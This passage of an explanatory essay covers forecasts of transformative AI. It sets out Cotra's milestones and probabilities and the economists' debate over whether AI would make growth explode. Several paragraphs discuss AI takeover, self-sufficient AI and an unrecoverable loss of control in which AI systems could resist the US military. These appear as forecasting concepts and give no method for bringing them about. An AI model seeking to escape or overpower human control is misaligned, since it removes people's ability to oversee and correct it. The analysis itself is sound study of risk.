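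By 2025 Cotra was also dissatisfied with "AGI". In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded that October, she described a panel of about ten speakers. Seven or eight expected AGI by 2030, even though the moderator had defined it as AI that can do everything humans can. Eight of the speakers also expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. When Cotra pressed them, some said AGI more or less existed already. She preferred the term "top-human-expert-dominating AI", which the researcher Ryan Greenblatt uses for a system that is better than any human expert at every task people can do remotely. She expected it in the early 2030s.

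Cotra raised a version of the hoarding problem in the same interview. A leading company might keep its best AI for internal use and release weaker products, so the public could miss a rapid acceleration in research. She wanted companies to report how much they relied on AI to write and review code. She said that faster discoveries inside a company would be a very clear signal, but would come very late.

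In January 2026 Cotra proposed another milestone, self-sufficient AI, in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She defined it as a population of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, robots and factories it depends on, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Cotra said that different purposes call for different milestones, and that professionally she was interested in whether AI could take over the world. AI systems that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would destroy themselves too. She accepted that AI might take control while still relying on people for physical work, so self-sufficiency could come after the point of no return. She had considered forecasting the ability to take over directly, but found "takeover" too confusing to define.

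This target reverses her 2020 approach to deployment. An AI system that could run power plants and chip factories does not meet the new definition until enough robots and automated factories are in place. Cotra called this "a feature rather than a bug". She expected companies to automate AI production as soon as they could, and thought anyone who expected otherwise disagreed with her about the future in an important way. She believed self-sufficient AI was possible within five years and more likely than not within ten. Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, debated the question with her in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* and thought such AI might never arrive.

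Later that month, Cotra gave probabilities for four milestones by the end of 2026.

| Milestone | What it requires | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly full automation of AI research | The leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and slow its progress by less than 25% | 10% |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI | One system achieves ambitious long-term goals in any field better than the leading expert, for similar time and cost | 5% |
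| Self-sufficient AI | AI systems could survive and multiply without people | 2.5% |
| Unrecoverable loss of control | AI systems operate outside anyone's control and could withstand the US military's efforts to stop them | 0.5% |

None of the four mentions economic growth. Unrecoverable loss of control is closest to Kokotajlo's point of no return. It is narrower, though, because people could lose most of their influence well before an AI system could resist an army.

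Kokotajlo's forecasts now also concern an ability. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moves his median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company has reached this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group's later *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened its timelines slightly.

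Cotra made a similar comparison the basis of a more general scheme in another 2026 post in Planned Obsolescence. When people expect powerful AI within a few years, she warned, a change in definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. She therefore defined three stages of automation by what would happen if people stopped working in a field:

- *Adequacy*: machines could make at least some progress on their own. In every major sector so far, output would fall to zero.
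- *Parity*: losing the people would slow progress less than losing the AI would.
- *Supremacy*: progress would speed up without the people, as in chess, where a human partner no longer helps a computer to win.

Cotra applied each stage to AI research and to AI production, which includes chips, factories and power. She expected adequacy in research within a couple of years, if it had not already happened, then parity perhaps two years later and supremacy within another year. Even adequacy would be hard to confirm, because no company would hand over its research to AI systems that could barely do it.

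## Whether such an AI would make the economy grow ten times faster

Cotra's 2020 forecast depends on how fast the economy grows, unlike the milestones she proposed in 2026. She assumed that a virtual human, used wherever it was profitable, would raise world growth from about 3% a year to 20–30%. If that is wrong, a developer could train the model she had in mind and still not have transformative AI by her definition.

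Davidson examined this assumption in his 2021 report. Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether economics offered a strong reason to think Cotra's probabilities for TAI were too high. Economists who forecast growth over that period mostly expect it to continue much as it has. In the best survey Davidson could find, experts predicted on average that output per person would grow 2.1% a year, and all of them seemed to give explosive growth (above 30% a year) less than a 10% chance. But the survey showed them growth rates only since 1900 and did not mention AI.

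### More output, more AI, more ideas

The economy now grows about a hundred times faster than it did around 5000 BCE, according to long-run estimates. Davidson explains most of this with a feedback loop in which new ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop speeds up because any number of people can use an idea at once. A society that doubles its factories and workers can double its output with the ideas it already has, so if its stock of ideas also grows, output more than doubles.

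The loop broke around 1880, when people in the richest countries began to have fewer children as they became richer, so extra output no longer produced extra people. Output per person in the leading economies has since grown at a steady 2% or so a year. AI that could replace workers would restore the loop, because extra output could buy more AI systems, which would produce more output and more ideas.

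The historical evidence for this account is suggestive but limited. The economist Michael Kremer compared five regions that were cut off from each other about 10,000 years ago, and found that their order by technology in 1500 exactly matched their order by initial population. The loop predicts this match, but there are only five cases, and Eurasia may also have had better plants and animals to domesticate. Figures for output before 1500 are so uncertain that growth may have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE to 1600 and then risen once, slowly, around the industrial revolution.

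Davidson therefore claims that growth would accelerate again if AI could replace human workers. He found the same result in many standard models of growth since 1900 once he assumed that machines could do people's work, so his case does not rest on the ancient data alone. A model by his colleague David Roodman simply extends the old trend instead. Its median date for the first year of explosive growth is 2043, but by that model the world economy should already be growing at about 7% a year.

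### A worked example

A simple formula shows how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work. Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, a technical note for Coefficient Giving, gives it as:

growth = *s* × *q* − *d*

Here *s* is the share of output that people invest in new machines, *q* is the yearly output from each dollar's worth of machines, and *d* is the share of machines that wears out each year. Suppose people invest a quarter of output, 5% of machines wear out, and *q* is 0.5. Machines worth $100 then produce $50 of output in a year. People spend $12.50 of that on new machines and lose $5 worth of old ones, which leaves $107.50 worth. Next year's output is 7.5% higher. With the same investment and depreciation, more productive machines give faster growth:

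| Yearly output per dollar of machines (*q*) | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.5% |
| 0.92 | 18% |
| 1.0 | 20% |
| 1.4 | 30% |

Full automation alone is therefore not enough to reach Cotra's threshold. At the top of her range, machines would have to produce output worth as much as they are in less than nine months. Latham-Proença found no credible estimate of *q* for an automated economy, which would need robots, data centres, mines, power stations and the machinery to build them all. A higher rate of investment would also help. His central figure of 18% comes from a model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which *q* is only 0.5 and a tenth of the machines wear out each year, but people invest 56% of output because the returns are so high.

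The formula gives a constant rate of growth as long as *q* stays the same. In Davidson's loop, *q* rises because AI systems also discover better ways to produce things, so growth accelerates until something stops it.

### What could hold growth down

Machines have taken over a huge amount of farming, manufacturing and calculation since 1900 without making the leading economies grow faster. Davidson explains this with a cheese sandwich. If machines make bread and cheese ever more quickly but a person still has to assemble the sandwiches, that person's speed limits how many get made. Similarly, farming became far more productive, but people wanted only so much food, so farming shrank as a share of output and further improvements hardly affected total growth. In a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, a single essential task that machines can't do eventually limits the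 growth of the whole economy.

This is a particular problem for Cotra's virtual human, which does only remote work, so people or robots would still have to lay bricks and nurse patients. Davidson thought such AI would probably lead quickly to good enough robots, but he didn't argue for this in his report, and he was not confident that a disembodied AI with human-level scientific skills would be enough. He also pointed out that growth could rise steeply for a while before the remaining human tasks became a large share of spending. A temporary rise might meet Cotra's definition, which, as Kokotajlo quotes it, sets no minimum duration.

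Demand could slow growth even if machines could do every task. One economist who reviewed a draft of Davidson's report put the chance of explosive growth in gross world product at about zero for this reason, while allowing perhaps a 20% chance of explosive growth in productivity. Suppose AI doubles productivity every year in one half of the economy but not in the other, which doesn't improve at all. The first half's products become so cheap that people spend less and less of their income on them. Because total growth is an average weighted by spending, it falls towards the rate of the half that isn't improving. People whose incomes rise by 10% a year may also decide to work much less.

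Davidson replied that average income worldwide is about a sixth of the American average, so billions of people could become much richer before they ran out of things to buy. The reviewer accepted that this might postpone the problem for a long time. But at 30% growth, a sixfold increase takes only about seven years, so catching up with America could sustain only a short burst of explosive growth. Davidson's better answer was that some wants have no obvious limit. For example, people may always pay for better health, and rival countries may always pay for military power. The reviewer agreed about health.

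Physical limits are harder to assess. New power stations, mines and chip factories take time to build, and some experiments can't be hurried. Davidson noted that China's economy has grown at nearly 10% a year for decades, that people manage businesses growing at 30%, and that bacteria multiply far faster. These examples show that rapid growth is possible for something that can draw on resources from outside itself. A company growing at 30% buys materials and hires staff from an economy growing at 3%, but the world economy has no outside supplier.

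Research also gets harder as people make the easier discoveries. Davidson's models include this effect, and in most of them growth still accelerates because the number of AI researchers rises faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas.

### Davidson's estimate

Davidson concluded that explosive growth this century is "plausible but far from certain". In an appendix he put the probability at about 30%, built up from three judgements:

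- a 45% chance that a "virtual worker", much like Cotra's virtual human, exists by 2080;
- an 80% chance that AI able to replace workers would tend to cause explosive growth;
- a 75% chance that no unexpected bottleneck would prevent it.

The last two probabilities multiply to 60%, which is the figure relevant to Cotra's definition. The first relies heavily on Cotra's own forecast, so the overall 30% is not an independent check on that forecast. Davidson's test was also stricter than hers, since he required output *per person* to grow by more than 30% a year for over a decade. He might have given 20% growth a higher probability.

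These numbers are uncertain. In the main text he claimed only that the conditional probability was above one third and the overall probability above 10%. He also said that his overall estimate might be as low as 15% or as high as 60% on a different day. Even so, at 60%, Cotra's transformative model would have a substantial chance of falling short of her threshold.

### What exactly would be growing

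Korinek, an economist who studies AI, reviewed Davidson's draft and first asked "growth in what?" GDP measures final goods, the things people consume and the long-lasting equipment they use to produce more. Korinek explains in *Comments on GWP Growth* that most of what an AI system uses, such as electricity and server maintenance, is an intermediate good and isn't counted separately in GDP. If demand from AI systems raises the price of energy, real GDP could even fall.

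Korinek imagined two islands that trade with each other. People on one sell oil to AI systems on the other and buy remarkable services in return. The AI island's economy almost doubles every year. The human island's GDP rises only modestly, because the services are a small part of what people buy and energy costs them more each year. Korinek considered something like this one of his central scenarios. It would clearly be a transformation, but it would never meet Cotra's threshold, however widely people used the technology. The scenario requires the AI economy to expand without much investment that counts as part of the human economy, since new data centres are equipment and are included in GDP.

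GDP is also a poor measure of the value of new products. To calculate real growth, statisticians compare the quantities of goods in two periods using a common set of prices, but a new product has no earlier price. Suppose a drug that cures a common cancer goes on sale for $1,000, and patients pay for it by spending $1,000 less on older treatments. Measured output barely changes, although the patients may live decades longer. After that, the drug adds to growth only as more people buy it.

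Davidson credits Korinek and the economist Philip Trammell with noticing a related flaw in the model by Aghion and colleagues, which he had used to judge how much automation explosive growth requires. Adding a new task to that model can only reduce output, so the model can't represent an invention that makes people better off by giving them something new to do or buy.

Rapidly falling prices cause another difficulty, because measured growth then depends heavily on which year's prices are used. Suppose an economy spends $90 on ordinary goods and $10 on computing. In one year the price of computing falls by 90% and people use ten times as much, so they still spend $100. Valued at the old prices, output has grown by 90%, from $100 to $190. Valued at the new prices, it has grown by about 10%, from $91 to $100. A common compromise, the geometric average of the two, gives 44%. Whether that year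 meets Cotra's test therefore depends on the method used. The choice of prices matters much less when growth is 3%, because few prices then change this quickly.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

Economists have since modelled AI in more detail. In *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2025) compared two futures for one advanced economy. In "Tool World", AI only assists people. In "Agent World", it can do any job at least as well as a person and can copy itself. Across 1,000 simulations of 2025 to 2045, growth averaged 2.0% a year in Tool World and 5.8% in Agent World.

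That average is well below Cotra's threshold, even though the AI in Agent World is more capable than a virtual human. But the results vary enormously between simulations. When AI systems made up at least 90% of researchers, Agent World was growing at least 25 percentage points faster than Tool World by 2045, but the gain was small when they made up less than a quarter. Most of the variation comes from how many AI workers a given amount of computing hardware can support, which Sytsma could narrow only to a thousandfold range. He assumed that the AI is safe and that displaced workers find other things to do, and he set no limit on energy.

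Korinek returned to the subject with Charles Jones and others in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, part of the company that develops the Claude models. The paper models three paths to 2030 without attaching probabilities to them. Growth in 2030 is 2.4% in the modest scenario, 5.4% in the substantial one and 15.4% in the extreme one, compared with 2.0% without AI. In the extreme scenario, AI affects about half of today's cognitive work and more than doubles productivity on it, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

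Even the extreme scenario falls short of 20%, but its assumptions are narrower than Cotra's. It leaves out robots and most of the feedback from AI research. It also assumes that people use AI for only 60% of the tasks AI could do, whereas Cotra's definition assumes that they use it wherever it is profitable. Some of the other 40% might not be worth automating, but full deployment would probably bring the economy closer to her threshold.

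Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, considers the long run, after AI can do all valuable work and computing power has become abundant. He divides work into "bottleneck" tasks, without which the economy can't keep growing, and "supplementary" tasks, without which it can. Machines eventually take over all the bottleneck tasks. From then on, output grows at the same rate as computing power. If AI also does scientific research, output grows faster:

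growth of output = growth of computing power × (1 + 1/*β*)

*β* measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Davidson cites an estimate from American data which implies that *β* is about 3.1. Output would then grow about a third faster than computing power, so for output to grow 30% a year, computing power would need to grow about 23% a year.

That is slower than in the past. By Restrepo's figures, the world's computing power rose a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, or about 29% a year. But computing was a small part of the economy then and could draw labour, energy and materials from the rest. Restrepo assumes that growth continues once computing power does nearly all the economy's work, and doesn't explain what would sustain it. This is the same uncertainty as the value of *q* in the simpler formula.

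| Case | Growth per year | Reaches 20–30%? |
|---|---|---|
| Latham-Proença, machines take over 75% of the tasks people now do | 12.1% | No |
| Latham-Proença, machines do everything | 18% | Just short |
| Sytsma, average for Agent World | 5.8% | No |
| Sytsma, AI makes up at least 90% of researchers | At least 25 points above Tool World by 2045 | Yes |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | 15.4% in 2030 | No |
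| Restrepo, AI does all essential work and science | About a third faster than computing power | Yes, if computing power grows by roughly 15–23% |

In every case that reaches the threshold, AI does nearly all research or all essential work. Those conditions are close to the automated scientist Cotra described, and they require much more than very useful AI.

The extreme scenario by Korinek and colleagues fails Cotra's test, but it would easily pass a lower one, such as productivity growth of three to five times the historical average. Productivity here means output that more labour and equipment can't account for. In these scenarios, productivity grows by 1.0% a year without AI, 2.3% in the substantial scenario and 7.3% in the extreme one, so the substantial scenario would fail even the lower test.

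### What present growth can show

World output still grows by roughly 3% a year, but AI has improved quickly at remote work, which Cotra used as her illustration. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents' work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

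Cotra's definition assumes full deployment, so 3% growth in 2026 doesn't show that Claude Fable 5.2 falls short of TAI. The model was available for only the last few weeks of that year, and most firms had not reorganised their work around it.

The index is better evidence about capability. An agent that fails on more than half of freelance projects is not yet a virtual human, although Cotra allowed that a system with a different mix of strengths might be enough. Even a score of 100% would not show whether the economy would grow ten times faster, because freelance projects are a small part of the economy and the score doesn't measure how much output would rise if AI did them all.

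Economists can look for earlier signs than a jump in GDP. William Nordhaus proposed seven tests of whether information technology was leading the American economy towards explosive growth, such as whether owners of capital were receiving a rising share of income. With data up to 2014, five of the tests showed no such movement, and the other two suggested a date around 2100. Newer data would be more informative, but these tests, like GDP, measure the effects of technology that people have already adopted.

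A rise in growth would also be ambiguous, because building data centres adds to GDP before the AI systems inside them have done any work.
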